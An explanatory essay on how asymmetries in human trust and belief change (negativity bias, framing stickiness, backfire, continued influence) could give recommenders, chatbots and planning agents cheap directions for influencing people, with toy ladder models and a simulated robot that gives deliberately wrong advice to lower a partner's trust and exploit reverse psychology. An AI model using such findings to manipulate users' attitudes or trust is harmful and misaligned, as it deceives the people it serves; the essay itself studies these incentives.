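# How asymmetric human belief dynamics create cheap directions for AI influence

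## The question, the terms and a small worked model

People's attitudes often move more easily in one direction than in the other. Trust usually falls faster than it rises, and some opinions outlast whatever caused them. Psychologists have long studied this asymmetry, and it now matters for artificial intelligence because software picks much of what people read and hear. A recommender system, the program that selects and orders the items in a feed or an online shop, shapes attitudes as a side effect of its choices, and so does a chatbot that answers questions. Some of these systems choose actions for their later effects, which include effects on people's future attitudes. The question is whether such a system will tend to push people in the direction their attitudes move more easily.

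Saying that a governor saved 40% of 10,000 jobs threatened by budget cuts is equivalent to saying that the state lost 60% of them. Boydstun, Ledgerwood and Sparks (2017), in *A Negativity Bias in Reframing Shapes Political Preferences Even in Partisan Contexts*, showed American adults both descriptions, in one order or the other, and asked after each how they felt about the governor and the opponent. Among people who saw no party labels, switching from "saved" to "lost" moved preferences by an average of 19.96 points on a 100-point scale, while switching from "lost" to "saved" moved them by only 12.17.

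Now suppose a news app picks this voter's articles, and readers with strong feelings about the governor, warm or hostile, open more stories than indifferent readers. Hostility is quicker to produce than warmth. Whether the app's software ends up producing hostility depends on the voter, how far ahead the software counts gains, and what counts as a gain.

### Terms

Reward is the number that designers build or train a system to maximize, such as clicks, minutes of viewing or thumbs-up ratings. The horizon is the number of future steps whose reward the system counts. A planner is a system that chooses actions for their effects over several steps, including effects on people. A myopic system chooses each action only for its immediate reward.

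Many systems discount later rewards gradually, with no sharp cut-off. They multiply a reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. A factor of 0 makes the system completely myopic.

An attitude is any state of a person that shapes their judgements and choices, such as a belief, a preference or a level of trust. The cheap direction is the one in which the system can produce a given change of attitude with less time, effort or lost reward, though the change may still harm the person badly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) says that an influence incentive exists when every policy that is best by the system's objective changes the person's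 attitudes compared with the system doing nothing. A policy is a rule that fixes what the system does in each situation. If even one of the best policies doesn't change the person's attitudes in this sense, there is no influence incentive. The definition doesn't specify a direction, so a system can have an incentive to change attitudes in the direction opposite to the cheap one.

Myopic systems also influence people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait. A one-step recommender picks a misleading headline because it brings a click now, and the user becomes disillusioned with the recommendations. This loss of trust is a by-product, and a system with a longer horizon would avoid it because trust brings later clicks. But a myopic system cannot accept a worse result today to make the user more profitable next month.

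Real feeds are hard to place between the myopic recommender and the planner. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual design as a model that predicts how likely the user is to engage with each item, and a feed that shows the highest-scoring items first. It describes recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, the standard way to build a planner, as still "largely experimental". This suggests that most feeds are myopic, but how myopic depends largely on what the model predicts. At the image-sharing site Pinterest, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, added rewards for what users do later in the same session, such as the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommended image, with a discount factor that gives more weight to earlier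 actions. Pinterest now uses these rewards in its home feed, related images, search and notifications. The rewards cover only a single session, although the engineers screened candidate signals by whether they predicted that a rarely active user would become a regular one over the next two weeks.

Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender built on prediction can end up acting like a long-term planner. Such a recommender always picks the item with the best predicted long-term result, such as total watch time in a session, and then retrains on what happened. This repeats the two steps of a standard planning method, which are to estimate how well the current policy does and then improve on it. With accurate enough predictions, the recommender converges on the policy that a planner would choose. Carroll and colleagues concede that practice may fall well short of this, because such predictions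 are difficult, users and content keep changing, and platforms filter and reorder what the model selects. Still, the quantity a feed predicts is a better guide to how far ahead it optimizes than the name of its training method.

### Three asymmetries and a difference in payoff

A response asymmetry means that equal pushes move an attitude further one way than the other. The governor experiment measured something close to this, but the two groups did not start their second move from the same place because the first description had already pushed them apart. The easy direction is not always the negative one. *When Good Is Stickier Than Bad* (Sparks and Ledgerwood, 2017) deals with the reverse pattern, in which the favourable description is harder to dislodge.

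An attention asymmetry means that one kind of content draws more clicks or replies than its opposite, whether or not it changes attitudes. *Negativity drives online news consumption* analyses how negative words affected which stories people chose to open on Upworthy, a website that pioneered clickbait. A reader can click on a grim headline without changing their opinions. Because the click is immediate, an attention asymmetry can shape the choices of a myopic feed as easily as those of a planner.

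In a persistence asymmetry, a change in one direction lasts after its cause is removed, while the opposite change does not. A possible example comes from the social network X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction among people who had been using the chronological feed. Switching it off for people already on the algorithmic feed produced no comparable movement back, partly because they kept following accounts they had found through it.

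All three are distinct from a difference in payoff, where one destination is worth more to the system, however easy or hard it is to reach. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests two ways a payoff difference could arise in a recommender. More content may exist for some tastes than for others, and users with a strong taste for one kind of content may engage more than users with neutral tastes.

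A toy rule from De Pasquale and colleagues shows how easily an observer could confuse the reward for changing an opinion with how easily the opinion changes. A user's opinion is a number x between 0 and 1, and each recommended item has a stance r on the same scale. After each item the opinion becomes (1 − α)x + αr, where α is the strength of the item's pull. The pull is equally strong in both directions, so the two extremes are equally easy to approach from the middle. For simplicity, they take engagement to be proportional to x times r. Engagement is therefore highest when a user at 1 sees items at 1, and a user at 0 produces none, whatever the feed shows. A planner rewarded for engagement would move everybody towards 1. Someone who saw only the result might conclude that people drift upwards easily, although the rule gives them no such tendency.

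Giving α two values adds a response asymmetry to the same rule. If α is 0.2 for downward items and 0.1 for upward ones, a user who starts at 0.5 comes within 0.1 of the bottom after 8 items and within 0.1 of the top after 16.

### A ladder with an easy way down

A simpler model keeps that two-to-one ratio and uses only arithmetic. An attitude is a position on a ladder, and it starts five rungs from the bottom and five from the top. The system needs one round to move it down a rung and two to move it up a rung, so the bottom is five rounds away and the top is ten. The system receives a reward of 1 for each round the attitude spends at either end, and nothing for other rounds. In the news app's case, the two ends could be strong dislike and strong liking of the governor, and the reward could be the extra stories that readers with strong feelings open.

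| Rounds in the horizon | Reward for going down | Reward for going up | Pay per round the top needs to win, if the bottom pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 0 | no amount is enough |
| 20 | 15 | 10 | more than 1.5 |
| 100 | 95 | 90 | more than about 1.06 |

When the two ends give the same reward per round, going to the bottom earns H − 5 over H rounds and going to the top earns H − 10, so the planner goes down at every horizon longer than five rounds. The advantage is always five rounds of reward, the same at 100 rounds as at 20, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as the horizon grows. Ease therefore decides a long-horizon planner's choice only when the two ends are nearly equal in value.

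The results are different for short horizons. With five rounds or fewer, neither end yields a reward in time, so doing nothing is as good as any other policy and no influence incentive exists. A myopic system therefore has no reason to leave the middle. With six to ten rounds, only the bottom can yield a reward, and no prize at the top, however large, would draw the planner upwards. With 11 rounds, the reward at the top would have to be more than six times the reward at the bottom to do so. The pull towards the bottom is therefore strongest for a system that plans just far enough ahead to benefit from the quick change but not from the slow one. The pattern is similar for a system that has no cut-off but discounts future rewards. To draw it upwards, the reward at the top must be more than 1.69 times the reward at the bottom with a discount factor of 0.9, but only more than 1.05 times with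 a factor of 0.99.

A one-off loss from travelling matters less over a longer horizon, which control theorists know as part of the turnpike property, named after the American word for a toll motorway. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) describes a wide class of problems in which the best path over a long horizon spends most of its time near one steady state, regardless of where it starts and ends. It quotes an explanation by the economist Paul Samuelson and co-authors. If two places are close together and far from the motorway, the best route between them may never touch it, but if they are far enough apart, the detour to the motorway is always worthwhile. Similarly, when the top of the ladder gives a slightly higher reward, it can't be reached in 8 rounds, can be reached in 20 but isn't worth the detour, and is worth it in 100. Trélat and Zuazua's theorems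 concern smoother problems than this one, so their intuition applies to the ladder but their proofs do not. Carroll and colleagues prove a closely matching point for a model user with two possible sets of preferences. They show that the rewards from any fixed number of initial steps make no difference to the long-run average.

So far the attitude has stayed wherever the system left it. Suppose instead that after every five rewarded rounds it slips one rung back towards the middle, and that the reward stops until the system restores the attitude. At the bottom the repair takes one round, so the long-run average reward is 5/6 per round. At the top it takes two, so the average is 5/7. The planner will therefore choose the top only if a rewarded round there earns more than 7/6, or about 1.17, times as much as one at the bottom. A longer horizon does not remove this requirement. Over 100 rounds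 the totals are 80 and 65, and over 1,000 rounds they are 830 and 708, where the top still needs 1.17 times the reward. The gap between the two totals, which used to stay at five, now widens by about one unit of reward every eight rounds. A response asymmetry that the system has to overcome repeatedly has the same long-run effect as a difference in reward.

Persistence can reverse this result. If the attitude still slips at the bottom but holds at the top, going down does better over 20 rounds, 13 to 10. Over 100 rounds, going up does better, 90 to 80, even though each upward rung still takes twice as long. For a planner with a long horizon, how long an attitude lasts can matter more than how quickly it moves. An experiment that measures only the size of people's first reaction would therefore lead to the wrong prediction about the planner's direction.

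The last case returns to the ladder without slipping and sets the reward at the bottom to zero. Moving down is still twice as fast, but the planner no longer does it, because an easy move helps only if it leads to a reward. With 20 rounds, the planner climbs to the top and earns 10. With ten rounds or fewer, it gains nothing by moving in either direction. In the news app example, this corresponds to readers who stop opening political stories once they come to dislike the governor.

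### Four questions for any case

The answers to the same four questions determine whether a simulated robot, a social media feed or a chatbot behaves like the planner on the ladder.

1. Is the human response uneven? It matters whether researchers measured the unevenness in people or wrote it into a simulation, and whether they measured attitudes or only clicks.
2. Does the system plan ahead? What counts is the horizon of its reward compared with the time that the attitude takes to change. A feed that counts one session is close to myopic about an opinion that shifts over seven weeks.
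3. Does its objective reward the place the easy direction leads to? If it does not, the unevenness gives a planner no reason to go there.
4. Does the system go there? An incentive describes the best policy, and a real system may never find that policy in training. The reverse also happens: a system can push people the easy way because negative posts draw clicks today, or because that end pays more, with no planning around human unevenness at all.

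## Which way human judgements move more easily, and whether they harden

Two reviews from 2001 gave the standard account of negativity bias, the tendency of bad events or information to weigh more than equally strong good ones. In one of them, *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) drew on studies of trauma, friendship, money, mood and first impressions, and concluded that the bias holds across most of psychology. They reported that bad impressions form faster than good ones and better survive evidence against them. If so, a bad impression is easy to create and hard to undo. They also held that many good events can outweigh a single bad one.

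The topic was too broad for a systematic search, so the reviewers wrote to a mailing list of psychologists and started from roughly 100 replies. They looked for exceptions and found hardly any. In a later interview, the British Psychological Society's *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, one of them said that other researchers had also looked without success. Rozin and Royzman were more cautious in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, calling the bias "far from universal" and pointing to a book devoted to positive biases.

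Showing that bad outweighs good requires comparing a good event and a bad event of the same size. This is possible with money, and people expect to be more upset by losing $50 than pleased by gaining it, but most of life has no such scale. One well-known study in Baumeister and colleagues' review found that lottery winners were no happier than other people about a year later, while people paralysed in accidents were less happy. But nobody can show that a lottery win is as good as paralysis is bad. Rozin and Royzman suggest looking instead for bad events that have an effect where the matching good events have none. They cite American presidential elections, in which the governing party lost votes because of economic downturns but gained virtually none from upturns.

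Rozin and Royzman also split the bias into four patterns. A bad event can affect people more than a good one of the same size, and its effect can grow faster as it gets closer in time or space. People also have a richer vocabulary for bad things. The pattern they consider most robust is that a mixture of good and bad seems worse than the sum of its parts. Suppose that losing $100 feels exactly as bad as winning $150 feels good. The loss dominates if a person who does both still ends up unhappy. The bias can disappear when the good and the bad are weak. They cite work in which people treated nearly neutral things as mildly good, and in which bad information dominated only when the good and the bad were both strong. The asymmetry might therefore be different for a long series of gentle nudges than for a single scandal.

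### Trust in the people who manage hazards

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, applied the idea to trust. He described a study in which 103 college students read 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant near their homes and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. They rated the bad items as having much larger effects. The only good item they rated as having a substantial effect was a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down. Slovic used the term "asymmetry principle" for the idea that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He added that distrust can sustain itself, because people avoid those they distrust and so miss experiences that might change their minds.

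The students predicted their own reactions, which may differ from how their trust would have changed. The good and bad items also were not equally informative. Suppose a careful operator has a 1% chance of an accident in any year and a careless one has a 10% chance, and a resident thinks the two equally likely. After a year without an accident, the resident should put the chance that the operator is careful at about 52%. After a year with an accident, it should be about 9%. It would take 25 accident-free years to make up for that one accident. This resident follows the rules of probability exactly and has no bias towards bad news, yet trust falls much faster than it rises. Someone trying to influence the resident would face the same difficulty whether this asymmetry came from bias or from correct reasoning.

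Later surveys examined how people's existing beliefs affect their response to news. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. They also examined the role of prior beliefs, since bad news about a technology may seem more believable to someone who already dislikes it. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) describes two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's general trust in the industry mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad. These surveys support the downward asymmetry for industries that many people are suspicious of, but they are weaker evidence about a person or product that starts with wide goodwill.

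### Switching from a good description to a bad one

Framing experiments come closer to applying equal pushes in opposite directions, because they change the wording but not the facts. Ledgerwood and Boydstun (2014), in *Sticky Prospects*, adapted a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 lives. Some people saw the options described first as lives saved and then as lives lost, and others saw the reverse order. Attitudes changed more when the wording went from saved to lost. The average difference across three comparisons was d = 0.54, where d is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

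Ledgerwood and Boydstun's explanation borrows from research on problem solving. A person who thinks of a box as a container for drawing pins is slow to see that it could also serve as a shelf for a candle. They proposed that a negative description fixes an idea in the mind in a similar way. In support of this, people took longer to convert a number of losses into the matching number of gains than to do the reverse.

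The governor experiment by Boydstun and colleagues was a preregistered test of the same effect, with the sample target and analysis plan published in advance. Of the 1,212 people analysed, 231 saw no party labels, and in that group the asymmetry was d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.66). If the scores followed a bell curve, there would be about a 61% chance that a random person who went from "saved" to "lost" shifted more than a random person who went the other way. So the effect is real, but plenty of people still move more easily upwards. Party labels strongly affected which candidate people preferred but had no detectable effect on the asymmetry.

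Sparks and Ledgerwood noticed that all this work concerned things people could lose, such as lives, jobs or health, so they ran five experiments that included things people could gain. In the first, 200 people read about a mental training programme that succeeded 60% of the time and failed 40% of the time. Half read that it was meant to prevent memory loss, and their attitudes shifted more when the wording went from success to failure, as in the earlier work. The other half read that it was meant to enhance memory, and their attitudes shifted more when the wording went from failure to success. The reported statistics correspond to differences of roughly 0.7 standard deviations for the possible loss and 0.5 for the possible gain.

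The second experiment, about a fruit extract meant to boost energy, did not reproduce the reversal. Among 103 people, attitudes changed by an average of 13.86 points when the description switched from good to bad and 8.45 points when it switched from bad to good, a difference that could be due to chance. Sparks and Ledgerwood suspected that fruit extract was too familiar. They tested this in three more experiments, for instance by calling the same product either a "strawberry extract" or a "polyphenolic compound". Across the experiments, good descriptions of a possible gain were stickier than bad ones when the thing described seemed new, but not when it seemed familiar. For possible losses, bad descriptions were stickier in every case.

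Survey scales can produce false asymmetries, because somebody who starts near the top of a scale has more room to fall than to rise. *The Geometry of Belief Change* (Epstein, 2025) analyses how a person's first answer limits the second in this way. This is a fair worry about most of the framing experiments, but it cannot easily explain the memory experiment, in which the percentages and sliders were the same for both groups and the direction of the asymmetry still depended on whether the programme prevented a loss or offered a gain.

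In the two experiments of *Sticky Frames and What's in a Name*, the bias shrank when the second description concerned a different object, but not when the same object had a new name. A negative description of one policy may therefore do little to make people resist praise for another. People in the governor and memory experiments gave both ratings within about five minutes, so the results show only short-term resistance to the second description. The experiments did not test whether the first description would still matter a month later.

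### Judgements of character

Klein and O'Brien (2016), in *The Tipping Point of Moral Change*, asked how much evidence people need before they decide that somebody has become a better or worse person. *The moral tipping point*, a press release from their business school, Chicago Booth, describes an experiment about an office worker named Barbara. She sometimes held doors and gave compliments, and at other times jumped queues and spread gossip. Participants imagined that her behaviour had changed, and judged how many weeks the change would have to last before they considered her transformed. They decided she had become worse after a few weeks of bad behaviour, but needed many more good actions to decide she had become better, and gave her no extra credit simply for no longer being mean.

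One likely reason is that people grade bad deeds more finely than good ones. *The preference for potential in competence, not in morality* describes an experiment by Klein and Epley in which a professor received an $80,000 grant. People rated him as equally nice whether he donated $10,000 or all of it. When he instead found a bag containing $80,000, people thought worse of him for keeping all of it than for keeping $10,000 and handing the rest to the police. If people judge this way, larger good deeds soon stop improving their opinion of someone, while larger bad deeds keep lowering it.

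Another reason comes from *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly*, which starts from the idea that it is safer to suspect a moral person of an occasional immoral act than to expect kindness from an immoral one. A lapse by a moral person then fits what observers already thought possible, and most people will call somebody dishonest after a single dishonest act.

*When Small Signs of Change Add Up*, a review of research on how people decide that a lasting change has happened, also reports that these judgements differ for good and bad changes. But the result depends on the kind of information people receive. Most studies show people a run of good acts followed by bad acts, or the reverse. Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) instead studied new information that changes how people interpret an earlier act. They found a "positivity bias": people revised their judgements more in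 the favourable direction, partly because the new information led them to see outside causes for what the person had done. For example, learning that a colleague missed a deadline because of a family emergency can immediately restore a good impression of them, even when weeks of punctuality might not.

*Beliefs About Bad People Are Volatile* (Siegel, Mathys and colleagues, 2018) reports a result that seems to contradict the Barbara experiment directly. People predicted whether each of two strangers would give someone else painful electric shocks for money, and learned after each choice what the stranger had done. One stranger was more willing to give the shocks. According to *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation*, people were less certain about that stranger's character and changed their predictions about that stranger faster.

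*Modeling Morality in 3‐D* explains the mathematics. A belief about how reluctant the stranger is to cause harm moves after each choice according to the rule

new belief = old belief + (uncertainty × prediction error),

where the prediction error is the gap between what the stranger did and what the observer expected. In simpler learning models, a fixed number takes the place of the uncertainty. Suppose the observer is wrong by 0.5 about both strangers, with an uncertainty of 0.2 about the good one and 0.4 about the bad one. The belief about the good stranger moves by 0.1 and the belief about the bad one by 0.2. The full model accounted for 87% of the variation in predictions in the laboratory and 76% online, and did better than a model with a fixed learning rate.

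Two later studies found the same difference in certainty, but its size varied between groups. *A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder* compared 106 people without the disorder and 20 with it. Impressions of the bad stranger were less certain overall, but the gap was much smaller among people with the disorder. *Exposure to violence affects the development of moral impressions and trust behavior* found that men in prison were also less certain about the bad stranger, with a smaller gap among those who had seen or suffered more violence. An asymmetry that holds on average can therefore be weak in the person an AI system is dealing with.

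Both results about character can be true because the studies measured different things. Klein and O'Brien asked when people would declare that somebody had changed, which requires a belief to cross a threshold. Siegel and colleagues measured how far a prediction moved after each new observation. An observer can quickly come to expect a few more decent choices from a bad stranger without being close to calling that stranger good. The observers in the shock experiment also had no long-standing impressions to revise, because they were judging people who were new to them.

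Siegel and colleagues also found that after seeing a stranger behave badly, people more quickly updated their beliefs about an unrelated trait, the stranger's competence. They suggested that a sense of threat makes beliefs less fixed in general. If that is right, a bad impression can make later opinions easier to change in both directions.

### Good news about oneself

Several experiments have found the opposite of negativity bias when the information concerns people's own future. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How Unrealistic Optimism Is Maintained in the Face of Reality*, asked 19 volunteers to estimate their chances of suffering 80 misfortunes, such as cancer or a burglary. After each estimate they saw the average risk for people like them, and later they estimated their own risk again. They changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their first estimate than when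 it was higher.

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating*, argued that this method can show optimism where none exists. Suppose a fit non-smoker estimates their own heart attack risk at 20%, believes the average is 40%, and then learns that the average is 30%. The original scoring counts this as bad news because 30 is higher than 20. But heart attacks are rarer than the non-smoker thought, so they could sensibly lower their own estimate, which the experiment would record as a failure to accept bad news. Shah and colleagues used simulations to show that unbiased people could produce the published pattern. They also pointed out that nearly all of the events were bad and uncommon, which leaves more room for estimates to be too high than too low.

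Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic Update Bias Holds Firm*, replied that Shah and colleagues' experiments had confounds of their own. After correcting for these, they found an optimistic bias for pleasant events too, and they reported that people updated more nearly as probability theory prescribes after good news than after bad. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism Where There Is None*, then used the same method with events that are neither good nor bad and still found uneven updating. Optimism cannot explain that result, which is a strong reason to doubt that the size of the gap in such experiments measures optimism.

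Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, avoided the problem by designing an experiment with a known correct answer. They ranked people in groups of ten by their scores on an intelligence test and by how attractive other participants found them. Each person stated how likely they thought they were to hold each rank, then learned whether they ranked above or below a randomly chosen member of the group.

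Somebody with no idea of their rank in a group of ten should give each place a probability of one in ten, for an expected rank of 5.5. A person at rank r beats a random member of the other nine with probability (10 − r)/9, so the expected rank should improve to 3.67 after a win and worsen to 7.33 after a loss. Both changes are 1.83 places, so if such a person's estimate moves further after one result than the other, the difference comes from the person and not from the information. Eil and Rao found that people followed the correct calculation fairly closely after good news, but that their answers after bad news were more erratic and took less account of how strong the evidence was.

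Results from this cleaner design have also varied. Coutts (2019), in *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, compared information that bore on people's self-image, their earnings, or neither. Updating was uneven in all three settings, and the pattern was the same whether or not people had a reason to prefer one answer. The evidence that people favour good news about themselves is therefore weaker than the evidence that they trust a hazard's managers less after bad news. It would be risky to assume that flattery always changes people's beliefs about themselves more easily than criticism does.

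### Corrections and the backfire effect

A belief can also become entrenched, meaning harder to move once somebody holds it. Some entrenchment happens without any bias. If a belief is the average of all the evidence a person has seen, the fifth piece of evidence moves it one fifth of the way towards the new value, and the fiftieth moves it only one fiftieth. In the prison study, the men's uncertainty about both strangers fell as they saw more of the strangers' choices, which matches this pattern. Early information then moves a belief more than late information does, whichever way it points.

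*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) made the more dramatic claim that evidence against a belief can strengthen it, which became known as the backfire effect. Nyhan and Reifler gave students mock news articles in which politicians made misleading claims, and added a correction to some of the articles. In the first experiment, with 130 students, one article suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. Conservatives who also read the correction believed this more strongly than conservatives who did not. In a second experiment, with 197 students, 67% of conservatives who read a correction agreed that President Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue, compared with 36% of conservatives who did not read one.

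The original evidence for backfire came only from subgroups of small student samples, and even in the second experiment the correction about Iraq did not backfire in the same way. If backfire were common, an influencer could harden somebody's view by attacking it, and honest correction would do more harm than good.

*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections of 52 claims on more than 10,100 people, choosing political issues on which corrections seemed most likely to backfire. None reliably did. On average people moved towards the facts, even when the facts reflected badly on their own party. *Taking Fact-Checks Literally but Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood, 2020) tested corrections of Donald Trump's statements about crime during the 2016 election campaign. Trump's supporters came to hold more accurate beliefs about crime, but their opinion of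 Trump barely changed. A factual belief can therefore be easy to change without affecting the loyalty it seems to support.

### Opposed groups that move together

Older research had suggested that mixed evidence makes opposed groups disagree more. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, gave 48 students research for and against the death penalty. Afterwards, supporters said they were more in favour of it and opponents said they were more against it. The experiment relied on the students' own reports of how their views had changed. Every student read both kinds of research, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of either kind.

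Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the idea with large samples and randomly assigned people to see different evidence on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People on both sides tended to move in the direction of the evidence, and by similar amounts. Coppock (2023), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, found the same across a large collection of survey experiments. If a supporter at 70 on a 100-point scale and an opponent at 30 both read a favourable argument, they might move to 73 and 33. They would still be 40 points apart, which helps explain why many people believe political arguments persuade nobody.

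Parallel movement is strong evidence against the idea that opponents of a policy are immovable. It does not rule out a difference in how strongly people respond to favourable and unfavourable arguments, because both groups receive the same argument. Both could move three points after a favourable argument and six after an unfavourable one, and still move in parallel.

### What remains after a retraction

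Corrections usually work only in part. In Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many readers remembered the retraction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire, such as the thick smoke, because the retraction gave them no other explanation. They did this less when they were given another cause, such as arson.

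Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, confirm that misinformation usually keeps some effect after it is corrected, but the size of that effect is much less certain because their estimates are very different. Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, combined 52 samples with 6,878 people and found that misinformation persisted after correction by between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found an average remaining effect of only r = −0.05, where r is a correlation and 0 would mean no remaining effect.

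A false claim can keep affecting people's attitudes after they stop believing it. In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) gave people false and damaging information about a politician and corrected it immediately. Readers accepted the correction but still thought less of the politician than readers who had never seen the claim. Checking only whether readers believed the claim would miss this remaining harm.

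The effects of corrections also fade. *The Ephemeral Effects of Fact-Checks on COVID-19 Misperceptions* (Carey, Guess and colleagues, 2022) found that fact-checks in the United States, Britain and Canada reduced false beliefs about the disease at first, but the improvement did not last between rounds of the survey. Because corrections fade and retracted claims leave traces, whoever speaks first has an advantage, as does whoever can repeat a message after the other side has stopped. This does not always favour bad news. A false compliment may leave a trace just as a false accusation does, and Thorson's result alone does not show that accusations leave the larger one.

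### Why no direction is cheap for every judgement

The evidence supports several asymmetries, each tied to a particular kind of judgement.

| Judgement | Easier direction | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in those who manage a hazard | Down | Good: surveys on three subjects agree, though prior beliefs also matter |
| View of something described as a possible loss | From good to bad | Good: repeated experiments with d of about 0.4 to 0.5, but over minutes only |
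| View of an unfamiliar possible gain | From bad to good | Moderate: several experiments, one research group |
| Verdict that somebody's character has changed | For the worse | Good for runs of new behaviour; the reverse can hold when an old act gets a new explanation |
| Prediction of how a badly behaved stranger will act | Either way, and faster than for a good stranger | Good for the difference in certainty, which several groups share |
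| Beliefs about one's own risks and abilities | Up, after good news | Disputed |
| Factual beliefs about politics | Towards the evidence, on both sides | Very good: large samples and many issues |

Bad news about one option often helps its rival. Boydstun and colleagues measured preferences partly on a single scale that ran from the governor to the opponent, so each point the governor lost was a point the opponent gained. A system that profited from enthusiasm for the opponent could therefore produce it by criticizing the governor. Lowering opinion is easier only for the person or product that the information describes, and a campaign can choose which one to describe.

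The message can also change which direction is easier. The asymmetry reversed depending on whether the memory programme was said to prevent a loss or offer a gain, even though its success rate was the same. Similarly, a new explanation could repair a damaged reputation that another example of good behaviour may do little to improve. A planner that controls the wording, the order and the kind of evidence can therefore look for a description that makes its preferred direction the easier one.

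## A simulated robot that does better by losing its partner's trust

Slovic proposed that trust falls more easily than it rises. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, turned this idea into a rule that a robot could use when planning. In their simulation, a robot and a person search 15 sites in a town for threats. At each site the robot goes in first, estimates the danger and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. The person decides, goes in and finds out whether there was a threat.

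The team loses points for injuries and for time. If the person goes in without the gear, the team loses 110 points when there is a threat and 6 when there is not. With the gear, it loses 61 points with a threat and 50 without. Wearing the gear therefore gives a smaller expected loss when the chance of a threat is above about 47%. The robot's reward is the team's score, so it gains nothing from harming the person. It plans ahead, choosing its advice by calculating the expected score over all the remaining sites with a discount factor of 0.9.

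### The trust rule

The simulation keeps two running totals, α for good experiences with the robot and β for bad ones, and

trust = α / (α + β).

Advice counts as a success and adds 10 to α if it matches what was at the site; otherwise it counts as a failure and adds 20 to β. If α and β both start at 100, trust starts at 0.50. One success raises it to 110/210, or 0.52, and one failure lowers it to 100/220, or 0.45. Starting from 0.50, ten failures in a row would lower trust to 0.25, but raising it to 0.75 would take 20 successes, and the mission has only 15 sites.

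The rule comes from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, in which Guo and Yang (2020) fitted it to the ratings of 39 people who worked with four simulated drones and reported their trust after each of 100 trials. For most of them, a failure carried more weight than a success. The asymmetry therefore has some basis in data, although the two-to-one ratio is a round number that Guo and colleagues chose for the simulation. Even with that ratio, a success can change trust more than a failure does when trust is low, because there is less trust left to lose. When α is 50 and β is 100, for example, a success raises trust by 0.042 and a failure lowers it by 0.039.

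### Doing the opposite or ignoring the advice

In both versions of the simulation, the person follows the robot's advice with probability equal to their trust. When they don't follow it, the person in the reverse-psychology model does the opposite of what the robot advises, while the person in the disuse model ignores the advice and relies on a rougher danger estimate that the team received before the mission.

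Suppose trust is 0.2 and the robot calculates that the person should wear the gear. Under the reverse-psychology model, the person wears it 20% of the time if advised to and 80% of the time if advised not to. A trust level of 0.2 is therefore as useful to the robot as 0.8. The worst level is 0.5, where the person's choice is a coin toss whatever the robot advises. This closely resembles the ladder model, where there are rewards at both ends and moving down is quicker than moving up.

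A myopic robot would also give bad advice at a trust level of 0.2, because the benefit is immediate. Planning ahead changes the robot's advice when trust is near neutral. Suppose α and β are both 100, two sites remain, and the robot is certain that both contain threats. At the first site, its advice doesn't affect the chance that the person wears the gear. But good advice there raises trust to 0.52, so at the last site the person will wear the gear 52% of the time if the robot recommends it. Bad advice lowers trust to 0.45, so the person will wear the gear 55% of the time if the robot recommends going without. Bad advice at the first site therefore gives the robot more influence at the last.

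Guo and colleagues found this tilt when they calculated the robot's best policy. The robot switched from good advice to bad at a trust level slightly above neutral, so in a narrow band it gave bad advice to a person who was still more likely than not to follow it. At the last site, where future trust no longer matters, the band disappeared. This is direct evidence of a planner moving an attitude in the easier direction because it is easier, but the effect is small.

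Under the disuse model, trust follows the same rule, but the manipulation does not appear. Bad advice does harm if the person follows it and achieves nothing if they ignore it. Low trust also leaves the robot with less influence over later choices. As on the ladder with no reward at the bottom, uneven dynamics alone do not make the planner go down. In this simulation, the gain from low trust comes from the assumption that distrustful people do the opposite of what they are told.

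Guo and colleagues also tried the disuse model with a planner that treated the pre-mission estimate as correct. Low trust then became more valuable than high trust, because the robot calculated that it was better to let the person decide alone.

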